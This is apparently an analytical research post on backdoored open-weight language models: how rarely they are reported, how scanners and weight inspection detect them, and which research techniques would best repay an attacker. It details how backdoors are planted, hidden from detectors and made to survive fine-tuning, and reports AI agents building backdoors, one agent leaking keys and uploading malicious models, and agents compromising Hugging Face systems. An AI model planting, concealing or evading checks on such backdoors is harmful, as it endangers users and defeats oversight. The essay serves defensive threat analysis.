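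The malicious uploads of 2026 aren't weight-level cases, because the uploaders put the harmful part in bundled code, in a template or after the end of the weights. ThreatRoundup notes that the AI agent that leaked its own keys returned five hours later and uploaded a model with no weights, which drew no warning from Hugging Face. PoisonGPT did have altered weights, and Zeng and colleagues note that it still performed normally on standard benchmarks, but researchers made and uploaded it.

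Backdoored weights made for research are fairly common. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) released about 800 backdoored models for testing detectors. Anyone who finds a backdoor in a public model therefore has to work out whether an attacker or a researcher put it there.

### What the lack of cases rules out

Suppose attackers have put n backdoored models into circulation, and that people find and publicly report each one with probability d. The chance that the public has heard of none is

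(1 − d)^n.

| d | Chance of silence if 50 exist | Number of models at which silence has a 5% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | About 60% | About 300 |
| 5% | About 8% | About 58 |
| 20% | About 1 in 70,000 | About 13 |

Suppose someone starts out thinking it equally likely that there are 50 such models or none. If d is 1%, hearing of no cases should lower the probability they give to there being 50 models from 50% to only 38%. If d is 20%, they can practically rule that possibility out. The two sides of the dispute can therefore agree on the evidence and still disagree about what it means, because they assume different values of d.

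The formula assumes that people find each model independently, which favours the sceptics. An attacker who makes 50 models with one method may lose them all when somebody discovers the first. In the extreme case, where the 50 are always found together or not at all, the chance that none is found at d = 20% is 80% instead of 1 in 70,000. It is safer to let n stand for the number of separate campaigns, which is probably far smaller than the number of models.

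### Finding a backdoor by accident

Routine safety training may not remove a backdoor or expose it. In *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper from Anthropic, Hubinger and colleagues trained some models to repeat a hostile sentence when the prompt contained a certain tag, and others to write insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year. The backdoors survived three standard kinds of safety training: showing the model good answers, rewarding it for good answers, and provoking bad behaviour to train against it. According to Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, the third kind made the backdoors harder to detect.

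Users could also set off a backdoor by chance, because some backdoors respond to more than the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave backdoored models random pieces of the real trigger. In the smallest model, a single token (a word or fragment of a word) activated the backdoor about half the time, though another family of models was much less sensitive. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted trigger could also produce the harmful behaviour. In one of Hughes and colleagues' models, a backdoor meant to respond to one American president also responded to two others, up to 97% of the time.

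An attacker can reduce such accidents with extra training that teaches the model to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger. Editing the weights directly may also avoid many of them. One model that Zeng and colleagues edited never produced the payload in 2,169 recorded agent sessions without the trigger. That result is compatible with a true rate of about one session in 700, so a very popular model might misfire occasionally, and somebody might report it.

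Crude backdoors also damage the model in ways a careful user could notice. In a companion post, *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes and colleagues report that their backdoors often changed scores on a truthfulness test, by between about −7.5 and +10 percentage points. Many of the models also became easy to jailbreak, so various odd phrases made them ignore their safety training.

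But on a model hub, that second sign is often useless. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, counts more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, meaning that someone has altered their weights to stop them refusing requests. An attacker who hid a backdoor in one could attribute both the altered weights and the missing safeguards to abliteration.

### Scanning for the trigger

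Microsoft's February 2026 scanner, described by Bullwinkel and colleagues, looks for the trigger itself, using three signatures. First, backdoored models tend to process the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, and their output becomes less random when the trigger is present. Second, they tend to reproduce the examples used to poison them. Third, approximate versions of the trigger often activate the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact one.

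The scanner works in four steps:

1. It prompts the model with only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, and collects 510 outputs under different sampling settings. Some of these may be poisoned training examples.
2. It looks for fragments that recur across the outputs, using a technique from the study of DNA.
3. It gives each fragment x a score, L(x), and keeps the ten lowest.
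4. It puts those ten in front of ordinary questions or coding tasks and checks whether any of them changes the model's answers drastically.

The score in the third step is an average over several test prompts:

L(x) = average of (γA + δH + ζB).

A is the attention that the rest of the prompt gives to x, H is mainly the randomness of the output, and B is how likely the model still is to give its usual answer. The constants γ, δ and ζ set how much each part counts. A real trigger should make all three low.

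Bullwinkel and colleagues tested a scanner on models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. It caught 36 of 41 models with a fixed payload and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code, and it flagged none of the 13 clean models. The detection rate is impressive for a tool that isn't given the trigger, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still clear all 13 about a quarter of the time.

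Microsoft says the scanner needs the model's files, works best when the payload is always the same text, and may miss some kinds of backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues mainly studied fixed triggers, in models whose backdoors came from training on poisoned examples. The last step used a separate test for each of the two payloads, so a different kind of payload might need a new test.

A model with directly edited weights may have no poisoned examples to leak. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested for this leakage in a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have triggered it. The experiment tested only the scanner's premise, and with simpler sampling, but it suggests that a trigger based on tone or topic leaks much less than a fixed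 phrase.

Hughes and colleagues assumed that the defender already knows what bad behaviour to look for, which makes the task easier. They tried about 24,000 random tokens plus the real trigger on each model and ranked them by how often each produced that behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 settings. This is a good result, but a real defender's list might not include the trigger. Methods that searched for a trigger by optimising the prompt never found the planted one, and found general jailbreaks instead.

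In their companion post, they argue that a defender can't find a good backdoor without knowing the attacker's aim. Ordinary models contain many harmless behaviours that work like backdoors, such as switching to Spanish when told to, and a search for anything unusual would flag them. Their claim seems too strong, because Microsoft's scanner found working triggers without being given the payload, though its tests covered only two simple payloads. Even knowing the payload isn't always enough. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use a known bad action to find a trigger with a meaning, such as a statement that it is 2028. They succeeded on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

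In November 2026, Harabor and colleagues tested whether a user could switch off a backdoor without finding its trigger, using 16 backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters. They used activation steering, which pushes a model's internal activity in a chosen direction while it runs. They took one direction from six questions that Anthropic had used in earlier work on detecting sleeper agents, and it worked no better than random directions. No single push switched off the backdoor across a whole family of models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger did better, but a user who knew the trigger would already have found the backdoor. The study tested removal, so it provides little direct evidence about d, but it does mean that a user with a vague suspicion has few options besides discarding the model.

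### Inspecting the weights

The other approach is to look for signs of tampering in the weights, without considering the trigger. Zeng and colleagues built a detector for Lazarus, their method of editing a few neurons. It checks the neurons in the model's last feed-forward layer, where Lazarus makes its edits, for weights of unusual size or direction. It flagged 32 of 35 edited models (91.4%) and 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%).

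They also gave whole models to two AI systems, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. Each system had up to two hours to inspect each model and no clean copy to compare it with.

| Method | Edited models flagged | Clean models flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detector | 91.4% of 35 | 9.7% of 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% of 114 | 1.0% of 103 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% of 114 | 1.9% of 103 |

The AI auditors raised far fewer false alarms, but neither could reliably confirm that a model was clean. Astra reached no verdict on 102 of the 103 clean models, and Opus labeled 47 of the edited models clean.

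All the edited models came from applying one family of attacks to three original models. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that the detector still needs testing on other kinds of edit. The 91.4% detection rate therefore applies to an attacker who uses Lazarus much as published. It could be far lower for one who stores a backdoor elsewhere in the model or has read about the detector.

Backdoor defences are often tested under easy conditions. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on defences. More than 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two collections of tiny images, and almost none had been tested against an attacker who knew about the defence. The team also ran more than 3,000 experiments, in which the defences performed substantially worse on harder datasets and against stealthier attacks. Most of this work concerns image classifiers, so the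 figures don't carry over directly to language models, but they are good reason to treat a new detector's first results as a best case.

A backdoor is much easier to detect when the defender has the original model. Ordinary retraining changes many weights slightly, whereas an edit like Lazarus changes a few by a lot, so Zeng and colleagues recommend comparing each model with its supposed original. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026) reported that comparing the neurons of retrained models with those of the originals helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. When no original is available, *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* proposes making a substitute by training a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on harmless prompts. The differences that remain between the two tend to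 point to the hidden behaviour.

Few downloaders do any of this. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) assumes that someone who downloads a model typically can't compare it with the original weights and can only look at its answers. A skilled user can do more, since the original is often on the same hub, but the assumption probably describes what most people check fairly well.

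### False alarms across a whole hub

A hub could in principle scan the weights of every model it hosts. Düzgün's scan found 226,310 repositories with GGUF files. If the Lazarus detector had the same error rates on these as in its test, it would wrongly flag about 22,000 of them.

Suppose five of the repositories really had backdoored weights. Write t for the detection rate, f for the false-positive rate, N for the number of repositories and k for the number with backdoors. The share of alarms that are real is

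tk / (tk + f(N − k)) = 4.6 / (4.6 + 21,952) ≈ 0.02%,

or about one alarm in 4,800. For even half of the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to be about one in 50,000. To show with 95% confidence that a detector was that accurate, a tester would need to run it on roughly 150,000 clean models without a single mistake. Zeng and colleagues had 31. With so few, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere between 2% and 26%.

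The hub could pass the flagged models to an AI auditor such as Opus. If Opus's mistakes were independent of the detector's, the audits would reduce the 22,000 false alarms to about 430, which a team of people could investigate, and keep two or three of the real backdoors. But the audits could take up to 44,000 hours of machine time, and Opus and the detector probably make some of the same mistakes, because both react to unusual weights.

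The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because many GGUF repositories are compressed copies of the same popular models. Investigators who cleared one original could clear many of its copies with an automatic comparison. However, Zeng and colleagues tested models at their original precision, and compression changes the weights, so in that respect the calculation is too optimistic.

A company that uses only 20 downloaded models would expect about two false alarms and could quickly check both against the originals. Companies that do this raise d for the models they use, but not for the thousands of obscure models that nobody examines.

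### Tracing the harm to the model

If nobody scans the model, the backdoor could be discovered only after the attack, and the evidence may not point to the model. The program that a Lazarus payload fetches could copy the victim's passwords, and the attacker might use them weeks later from another computer. The victim would see a login with a valid password and would probably suspect phishing. Changing the passwords would seem to solve the problem, and the model would stay in use.

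Even investigators who found the command in the agent's log would have little reason to suspect tampered weights first, because agents make mistakes and some do serious damage without any backdoor. Hugging Face confirmed in July 2026 that an AI agent had attacked it, as Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'This one was different from anything we had handled before'*. Zeng and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that its own agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems that month, during internal cybersecurity tests with some safeguards disabled.

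Prompt injection is the other obvious explanation for a harmful command, but good records can rule it out, because an injected instruction must be somewhere in the text the agent read. An investigator with the full log and an exact copy of the model can replay the session up to the harmful command on both that copy and the original model. If only the suspect model produces the command, that is strong evidence of a backdoor. This should work well against Lazarus, which in one model produced the payload in at least 98.8% of triggered sessions. It would work much less well against a backdoor that makes code slightly less secure, because clean models also write insecure code.

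Public reporting requires every stage of this to succeed. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose victims notice the harm half the time, trace one noticed case in ten to the model, and publish two in five of those they trace. Then

d = 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 = 2%,

and the chance of silence with 50 independent models is 36%. If investigators traced nine cases in ten instead, d would be 18% and the chance of silence would fall to about 1 in 20,000. Better logs could therefore do more to make the absence of cases informative than a modest improvement in scanners would. They can't help with a backdoor whose trigger hasn't yet appeared, since it has done no harm for anyone to investigate.

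Nobody has measured d, and it surely varies a lot between attacks. For a crude backdoor in a popular model, with an obvious payload that affects many people, d is probably well above 20%, so the lack of reported cases is good evidence that attackers are not doing this on any significant scale. For a careful edit to a little-used model, aimed at one victim, d could easily be below 1%. Dozens of these backdoors could exist without anyone having reported one, though the lack of reports is not evidence that they do.

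## Which research techniques would pay an attacker

Because a careful backdoor could go unreported, counting known cases won't tell a defender which techniques to worry about. It is more useful to look at each technique as an attacker would and ask whether it is worth the trouble. Five tests cover most of what an attacker has to consider:

1. Access: the attacker must be able to alter the model, its training data, or the software or chips that run it.
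2. Skill and money: the attacker must be able to do the work, or get someone or something else to do it.
3. A route to victims: somebody worth attacking must end up using the altered system, and the trigger must reach it.
4. Payoff: the payload must produce something the attacker wants, such as passwords, money or secrets.
5. Advantage: the technique must do something that an easier attack, such as a malicious package or prompt injection, can't do.

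An attacker can't use a technique without the access it requires and a way to reach victims. Among the techniques that meet both conditions, the advantage over easier attacks probably matters most, since it best explained which earlier academic attacks reached real use. Poisoned chat templates would rank first on these tests, but they are excluded because attackers already use them.

### The competition: the Miasma worm

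Attackers already have alternatives to model backdoors, such as Miasma, a worm that spread through software projects in June 2026 and stole credentials from people who build software with AI tools. According to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, Miasma descends from Shai-Hulud, a worm that a group called TeamPCP first used in September 2025. A toolkit version of Shai-Hulud became public in May 2026, so later attackers didn't have to write their own worm.

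On 1 June, Miasma's operators poisoned 32 packages published under a Red Hat name. They had hijacked the publishing credentials, so the malicious packages carried valid supply-chain signatures. According to StepSecurity, someone used a contributor's account on 5 June to add files to one of Microsoft's GitHub projects. The files ran code as soon as a developer opened the project in an AI coding tool, even if the developer installed nothing.

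Within hours, GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in an automated sweep that took 105 seconds, though the number Miasma infected may differ. Microsoft later restored all of them and notified "a small number of customers" who might have downloaded affected content, according to Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft's GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials*.

Miasma does well on the first four tests. Its operators needed stolen accounts and a public toolkit, and they reached victims through projects that developers already trusted. Those developers were also valuable targets, because their machines often hold keys to cloud systems and customer data, as The Context's *Microsoft's Open Source Tools Were Poisoned to Steal AI Developers' Credentials* (2026) points out. Other attackers target developers too. Microsoft's *Inside a malicious Claude Code-branded extension and its persistent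 SSH backdoor* (2026) describes an add-on that used the name of a popular coding agent and gave an attacker lasting remote access.

People noticed the worm quickly, which was its main weakness. A backdoor in a model's weights needs no malicious file and might stay in use for months. It is therefore most attractive to an attacker who would rather keep access for a long time than reach many victims, or whose victims check their packages carefully but not their models.

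### The ranking

Here is how the research-only techniques compare:

| Place | Technique | Access | Skill and money | Route to victims | Payoff | Advantage over easier attacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Poisoned fine-tuning data or checkpoints for coding agents | Open to anyone | Moderate | Model hubs, shared datasets | High | Some: no malicious file, may last for months |
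| 2 | Edited weights in re-uploaded "uncensored" models | Open to anyone | Low with an AI agent's help | Model hubs | Moderate | Little while altered templates work |
| 3 | Add-on adapters | Open to anyone | Low | Model hubs | Low to moderate | Little |
| 4 | Backdoors that appear after compression or fine-tuning | Open to anyone | High | Model hubs, then other people's copies | Moderate | Only against hubs that test models |
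| 5 | BadEngram | Needs a model with a lookup memory | Uncertain | Limited to such models | Moderate | Uncertain |
| 6 | Backdoors in a network's architecture | Open to anyone | Moderate | People who adopt the design | Moderate | Survives retraining |
| 7 | Backdoors in compilers | Control of a software tool | High | Everyone who uses the tool | High | Almost none for a criminal |
| 8 | Provably undetectable backdoors | Control of training | Very high | The trainer's customers | High | Only against expert auditors |
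| 9 | Backdoors in hardware | Control of chip design or supply | Very high | Buyers of the chips | High | Reaches isolated systems |

The places are relative. First place means that a technique is more plausible than the others, not that an attack is likely this year.

### Coding agents

Many developers make a coding agent by fine-tuning an open-weight model on recorded sessions in which a stronger agent solved programming tasks. An attacker can slip poisoned sessions into that data, or do the fine-tuning and publish the resulting model (a checkpoint) for others to download. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues warned in *Trained to betray* (November 2026) that both routes can lead an agent to run an attacker's code. Three of these researchers also worked on the Kerkoporta paper, so the two Microsoft publications amount to roughly one body of evidence.

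For now, publishing a backdoored checkpoint looks more practical than poisoning someone else's data. When Syros and colleagues added one poisoned session for every four clean ones, the attack worked 33% to 63% of the time on unfamiliar software projects. With one for every two clean ones, it worked 84% to 95% of the time. An outsider could hardly supply that much of another developer's dataset, but an attacker who trains the checkpoint chooses all the data.

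These success rates are also more convincing than most because Syros and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the agent ran the command and it worked as intended. They needed one data-centre graphics card to plant each backdoor and four to repair the model's ordinary coding ability afterwards. A criminal could rent this equipment but would still need to know something about training models.

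A careful user might detect the researchers' backdoors, because the models mentioned the trigger in their written reasoning before acting on it. When the researchers left such reasoning out of the training examples, the attack worked at most 1% of the time on unfamiliar projects. This weakness may not last. In August 2026, Severi, one of the team, and other researchers reported that they had trained a poisoned model to keep its reasoning innocent-looking, though they did not test coding agents of this kind.

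Other studies suggest that an attacker needs far fewer poisoned examples. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned agents that browse the web or handle customers' orders. The backdoor made the agents send private information to the attacker's server. In the customer-service setting, the attack succeeded 97% of the time with 100 poisoned examples among about 4,000. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* cites a 2025 experiment that backdoored a code model with about 20 poisoned examples out of 450,000. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* describes another backdoor that needed as few as 90 poisoned examples.

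Syros and colleagues probably needed so many more poisoned examples partly because the two groups ran different tests. Boisvert and colleagues mostly tested their agents on new tasks of the same general kind as those in training. On familiar kinds of task, Syros and colleagues also got success rates of at least 86% with the smaller amount of poison, which fell short only on unfamiliar projects. A few dozen examples may be enough only if the attacker can predict what the victim will use the agent for.

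An attacker poisoning someone else's data also couldn't see the training run, so they wouldn't know whether they had added enough examples. In the customer-service experiments, 40 poisoned examples did nothing, 80 worked about 1% of the time and 100 nearly always worked. But adding another hundred examples to a public dataset takes very little effort.

*Malice in Agentland* also describes a way to poison training data without contributing any. Some developers collect training sessions by letting a strong agent work on live websites. An attacker can plant a prompt injection on a page the agent will visit, and if the agent obeys, its mistake becomes a training example. After fine-tuning, the planted text's success rate on the new model rose from 17% to 100% in the customer-service tests and from 41% to 92% in the web tests.

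This technique is closer to making a model susceptible to planted text than to giving it a secret trigger, because the researchers used the same text in training and testing. Still, it would give attackers who already use prompt injection an easy way to start poisoning models.

The backdoors in the same study's poisoned checkpoints also largely survived further training by a customer. After fine-tuning on thousands of clean examples, the attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time in the customer-service tests and 100% of the time in the web tests. However, Boisvert and colleagues had planted those backdoors using very high poisoning rates, 50% and 25%, so backdoors planted with less poison might be less likely to survive.

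Poisoned coding agents rank first because a successful attack would get the same kinds of passwords and keys as Miasma. But the attacker has to persuade developers to use an unfamiliar model, which is harder than hijacking a project they already use. A checkpoint that scores well on coding tests could make developers less reluctant to try it.

### Lazarus and "uncensored" models

Attackers have already used "uncensored" models as bait. People expect such models to have been altered, and those alterations would help hide a backdoor in the weights. Lazarus shows how small the additional change for the backdoor could be.

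A neuron in a language model responds to certain patterns in the text and then makes certain next words more or less likely. Its contribution to the model's calculation is roughly

a(h) × w,

where h is the model's internal summary of the text so far, a(h) is how strongly the neuron responds, and w is the direction in which it pushes the output. Some neurons hardly affect the model's output on normal text. Lazarus takes over a few of these in the last layer. It sets them so that a(h) stays near zero until the trigger appears, and so that each w pushes towards one token of the attacker's command. A command of seven tokens therefore needs about seven neurons.

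Zeng and colleagues edited seven of more than 12,000 neurons in the last layer of an agent model with 8 billion parameters. They fitted the edit with 23 example sessions, and the model produced the payload in at least 98.8% of triggered sessions. The attack was less reliable on a 27-billion-parameter model, where it worked 51% of the time with 23 examples and 83.7% of the time with about 2,400.

The figures describe what the models predicted when the researchers fed them recorded sessions. They do not show whether agents working freely would carry out the whole attack, which Zeng and colleagues say still needs testing. Syros and colleagues ran their backdoored models in real harnesses, which is one reason their technique comes first.

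An attacker who uses Lazarus also has to guess which harness the victim will use, because each harness has its own command format. When Zeng and colleagues tried to cover several formats with a single edit to the 27-billion-parameter model, the success rates in three harnesses were 26%, 75% and 40%. An attacker who uploads a model for strangers to use would probably get similarly mixed results.

Even so, the cost of the attack is unlikely to deter anyone. Suppose D people download the model, a share r of them run it as an agent with valuable access and come across the trigger, the payload works with probability s, and each victim is worth v dollars. The attack makes a profit if

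D × r × s × v > C,

where C is what the attacker spends. The agent campaign of November 2026 had 482 downloads. If r is 1% and s is 50%, that gives about 2.4 victims. An attacker who spent $50 would need to make only $21 from each. Adding two days of work valued at $500 a day raises this to about $436, which is still not much for a set of cloud passwords.

The value of r is a guess and could easily be far too high, because many people want uncensored models for private conversation or fiction and never connect them to anything worth stealing. An attacker could instead target security testers, as the agent campaign did, because testers want models that don't refuse requests and often let those models run commands.

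The strongest reason for attackers not to edit a model's weights is still that an altered chat template can deliver the same command with less effort. If hubs start checking templates routinely, attackers would have more reason to move the trigger into the weights. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* that Microsoft has not seen attackers use Lazarus so far.

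The article also mentions that someone could break into a company's accounts, development systems or model storage and edit a model already there. An intruder with that much access could usually steal data straight away, so a backdoor would be useful mainly for getting back in after the company had changed its passwords.

### AI agents now supply the skill

Until recently, only someone who understood how a neural network works internally could edit a backdoor into one. Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (*TrojanMaxxing*, November 2026) had AI agents do the whole task on five vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. Three judge whether an image is safe to publish, and two read text in documents and photographs.

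The researchers told an agent what the altered model should do and did not allow it to use training. Claude Opus 5.5 worked on all five models, and Claude Mythos 5.2 also tried the three moderation models. The agent studied the weights, changed some of them directly and designed its own trigger, a faint pattern that changed each pixel by at most 4 levels. It had no internet access, so it couldn't look up published attacks. A separate program scored its attempts on pictures the agent had not seen.

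The altered moderation models accepted 93% to 100% of the triggered pictures they would otherwise have rejected, and their accuracy on normal pictures changed by at most two percentage points. The two text-reading models gave the attacker's chosen answer 78% to 100% of the time. Most failures came from tall, narrow receipts. Each completed run cost less than $30, and the moderation runs took 1 to 2.5 hours.

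Other reports also describe backdoors made with little money or time. The security company ProjectDiscovery backdoored a model for under $50, and Chaos Labs published *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day*. Claude Code also came up with the central idea of Lazarus, so AI agents have now helped with both the research and the labour.

These costs leave out some expert work. Dabholkar and colleagues built a protected workspace for the agent, gave it special tools and wrote detailed instructions that included a method to follow. They also presented the job as ordinary weight editing. Anthropic's safety filters stopped one Mythos run before the agent had tried the target model, but not the others. A criminal can download the team's published materials, or try an open-weight agent that has no provider to stop it. The team tested only Claude models, so it is unclear how well an open-weight agent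 would do.

The edits were also fragile. One moderation backdoor still worked perfectly after compression, but compressing the altered models disabled most of the others and often left the model unable to handle normal pictures. That would be a serious problem for an attacker on a hub where most people download compressed models, though the attacker could test compressed copies before uploading them.

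It is hard to see who would pay for these backdoors. Someone who wants to get banned pictures onto a website would first have to get the website to install an altered moderation model. Someone who wants to cheat on expenses can forge the receipt without touching the model that reads it. TrojanMaxxing matters for the ranking because it shows that the skill is now easy to acquire, and the same approach may work on language models that control agents.

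AI agents make ordinary attacks easier too. The agent that uploaded a fake Llama model in November had built conventional password-stealing malware. Agents therefore enable more people to plant a backdoor without giving them much more reason to choose one over an ordinary attack. Their help matters most to attackers who already had a reason to plant one, such as an employee with access to a company's models but no training in machine learning.

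### Plausible under the right conditions

An adapter is a small file of extra numbers that changes how a large model behaves, and people share adapters that add a style or a skill. An attacker could train a backdoor into one for little money, because training an adapter changes far fewer numbers than retraining the full model. Syros and colleagues trained their backdoors as adapters.

However, Tanveer points out that a separate adapter is easier to inspect and remove than a change to the model's own weights. The attacker could merge the adapter into the model before uploading it, but the result would be another poisoned checkpoint. A poisoned adapter makes sense mainly when the victims already look for adapters, such as a company that runs one model with a different adapter for each customer. Adapters come third because they cost little to make and attackers already have a way to get them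 to victims, even though they offer little advantage.

Some backdoors stay inactive until the victim compresses the model. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira et al., 2024) demonstrated this. Compression rounds the weights, so different weights can become the same number. Rounding to the nearest tenth, for example, turns both 0.26 and 0.34 into 0.3. An attacker can look for weights that make the model behave well at full precision but badly after rounding. In the basic version, compression alone switches on the bad behaviour, so the attack is a backdoor in the strict sense only if the attacker also adds a trigger.

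A model that becomes harmful only when compressed would help an attacker because other people would distribute it. Volunteers who compress popular models would publish the harmful version under their own trusted names, and anyone who tested the original would find nothing wrong. But the attacker has to predict how the volunteers will compress it. Hiding the harm also gains the attacker little at present, because model hubs don't routinely test how uploaded models behave, so an attacker can upload a compressed model that is already harmful.

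*Finetuning-Activated Backdoors in LLMs* (Gloaguen et al., 2025) describes a related attack in which the harmful behaviour appears after the victim fine-tunes the model. Almost half of the participants in the survey by Grosse and colleagues fine-tuned other people's models, so there are many potential victims. They are also likely to be companies building products, which are more valuable targets than hobbyists. However, the attacker can't see the victim's data or settings, and so can't be sure the backdoor will appear. A company that tested the downloaded model would need to test it again after fine-tuning.

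BadEngram, published in October 2026, concerns models with an Engram memory, a large table in which the model looks up short sequences of words as it reads. The table suits a backdoor because an attacker could change what the model finds when it looks up one rare phrase. The attack works only if the victim runs a model with this kind of memory, which is the main reason BadEngram ranks fifth. It would rank higher if the design became common in popular open-weight models.

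### Poor choices for ordinary criminals

The remaining techniques are impressive research, but most of them require a position from which a criminal could do something simpler.

An architectural backdoor is in the structure of the network instead of the learned weights. Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (2022) that it can survive even if the victim retrains the network from scratch, which gives an attacker an advantage over poisoning the weights. But few people who run language models at home retrain them, and most use standard designs that their software already supports.

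An unusual network design often comes with its own code, which the victim must allow to run. An attacker who gets that permission can install malware immediately, as happened with the fake Qwen2 uploads. Architectural backdoors make more sense in file formats that store the network's structure along with its weights, where the attacker can add parts without supplying separate code. The altered Android models from 2021 worked roughly this way. Architectural backdoors therefore rank above the other three techniques in this group.

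A compiler translates a model into instructions for a particular type of chip. In *ImpNet* (2022), Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues showed that a malicious compiler could add a backdoor during the translation. Inspecting the training data or the original weights would not reveal the backdoor. But someone who controls a compiler on a developer's machine can already run programs there and steal the developer's passwords, so a criminal would gain almost nothing by altering a model instead.

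Provably undetectable backdoors come from cryptography. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues considered a dishonest company that trains a model for a customer. In one version, the trigger is a digital signature hidden in the input. If f is the honest model, the backdoored one gives

- the attacker's chosen answer, if the input x contains a valid signature;
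- f(x), otherwise.

Only the attacker has the secret key needed to make valid signatures. Someone who can only query the model can't find an input that exposes the backdoor unless they can break the signature scheme. An expert who can read the weights might still notice the part of the network that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues also built backdoors that stay hidden from such an expert, but only in restricted types of network, not in modern language models.

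The proof applies to detecting the backdoor in the model, not to detecting what the payload does. If a triggered agent sent passwords to a stranger, defenders could still see it in the network logs. Criminals also have little need for a mathematical guarantee, because simpler backdoors already get past most checks.

Hardware backdoors change a model's calculations inside the chip that runs it. In *Evil from Within* (2023), Warnecke and colleagues built one into the design of a chip for running neural networks. The backdoor replaced a few of the model's parameters as they passed through the chip, so the stored model stayed clean. The attacker needs access to the chip's design or manufacture and may wait years before the product reaches a victim, so an ordinary criminal would steal a password instead.

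### What might suit a state

A state can pay for specialists and wait several years, and it doesn't need each operation to make money. But it will still use a stolen password when that works. Elaborate backdoors become attractive when the target is well protected or when discovery would be damaging to the state, as with Flame.

Hardware backdoors would most clearly benefit an attacker, because an intelligence service with influence over a chip maker could reach systems that are cut off from the internet and run only carefully checked models. A payload that downloads a program from an outside server would fail on these systems, so the backdoor would have to do its damage locally, for example by giving wrong answers at a chosen moment. Compilers would also be useful to an attacker, because one altered compiler could affect every model an organisation prepares with it, even though each original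 file passes inspection.

An undetectable backdoor would suit a state that controls a company supplying models to foreign governments, since those governments might have experts inspect the weights. Present methods for making such backdoors do not extend to whole language models, so this is more a future possibility than a current option. A state that wanted a backdoor now could plant a simpler one and count on today's weak detectors to miss it.

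States may get the most practical value from backdoors that work only when a particular tool is available in the victim's harness. Syros and colleagues trained backdoors of this kind in two models. With the tool present, the attack succeeded 63% of the time in the smaller model and 95% in the larger one. Without the tool, it never succeeded in either model, even when the trigger appeared. A spy could use a restriction like this to leave most users unaffected and lower the chance that one of them reports something strange.

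AISLE describes triggers that depend on which codebase a file comes from. A model with such a trigger could write sound code for everyone except the developers of one important project, whose code would contain flaws that look like ordinary mistakes. An intelligence service might prefer these to a command that shows up in a log. Few criminals would have the patience for this, because they would have to find the flawed program in use and then break into it.

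Architectural, compression and fine-tuning backdoors could also help a state that knows its target's procedures. For example, a spy could design a backdoor for the program a ministry always uses to compress models. Adapters and uncensored models are less suitable because a well-run government office is unlikely to install either from a stranger.

### Where the ranking could be wrong

The order of the top two is uncertain. Poisoned checkpoints rank first because they have worked in real harnesses and would reach more valuable victims. But edited weights may soon be cheaper, and attackers already know that uncensored models attract downloads. A successful test of Lazarus with live agents in several harnesses would reverse the order. The first-place row also combines two quite different routes. If poisoning someone else's dataset had its own row, it would probably rank below edited weights,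 because the attacker controls so little of the training.

The techniques ranked third to fifth are close. Backdoors activated by compression would rise if hubs started testing full-size models before publication, because a backdoor that stays hidden until compression would then help an attacker pass the test. Adapters would fall if people kept using them mostly for style and conversation. BadEngram is the hardest to rank because its usefulness to an attacker depends on what model developers decide to build.

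The order of the lowest-ranked techniques is less certain than the table suggests, but this hardly matters for ordinary criminals. For a state, hardware could rank near the top instead of last if the target were isolated and its chips came from a supplier the state could influence.

The judgements about skill will probably go out of date first. A year ago, editing a model's weights to add a backdoor would have needed an expert, so it would have ranked below adapters. Compression backdoors could also move up the ranking if an AI agent learns to build them for a few dollars. The judgements about access should last longer, because an agent that can edit a file still can't get an attacker into a chip factory.

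## Whether frontier models need a different standard

A security team could accept this ranking for itself and still think that frontier developers should prepare for backdoors nobody has used. Banerjee and Aarne hold roughly this view. They doubt that criminals will bother tampering with frontier models, but they want special security requirements for frontier developers because of how far one backdoor could spread and who would be likely to plant it. They would limit these requirements to frontier developers partly to spare smaller developers the cost.

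### How far one backdoor could spread

A backdoor in a frontier model would reach every product built on it, not just one company and its customers.

A backdoor could also affect the developer's own work. Banerjee and Aarne note that the creator of Claude Code said AI had written all the code he contributed in December 2025. Anthropic uses its existing Claude models to generate training data, write research code, monitor AI agents on its systems and assess newly trained models. A backdoored model used for those tasks could poison its successor's training data and then help approve the resulting model.

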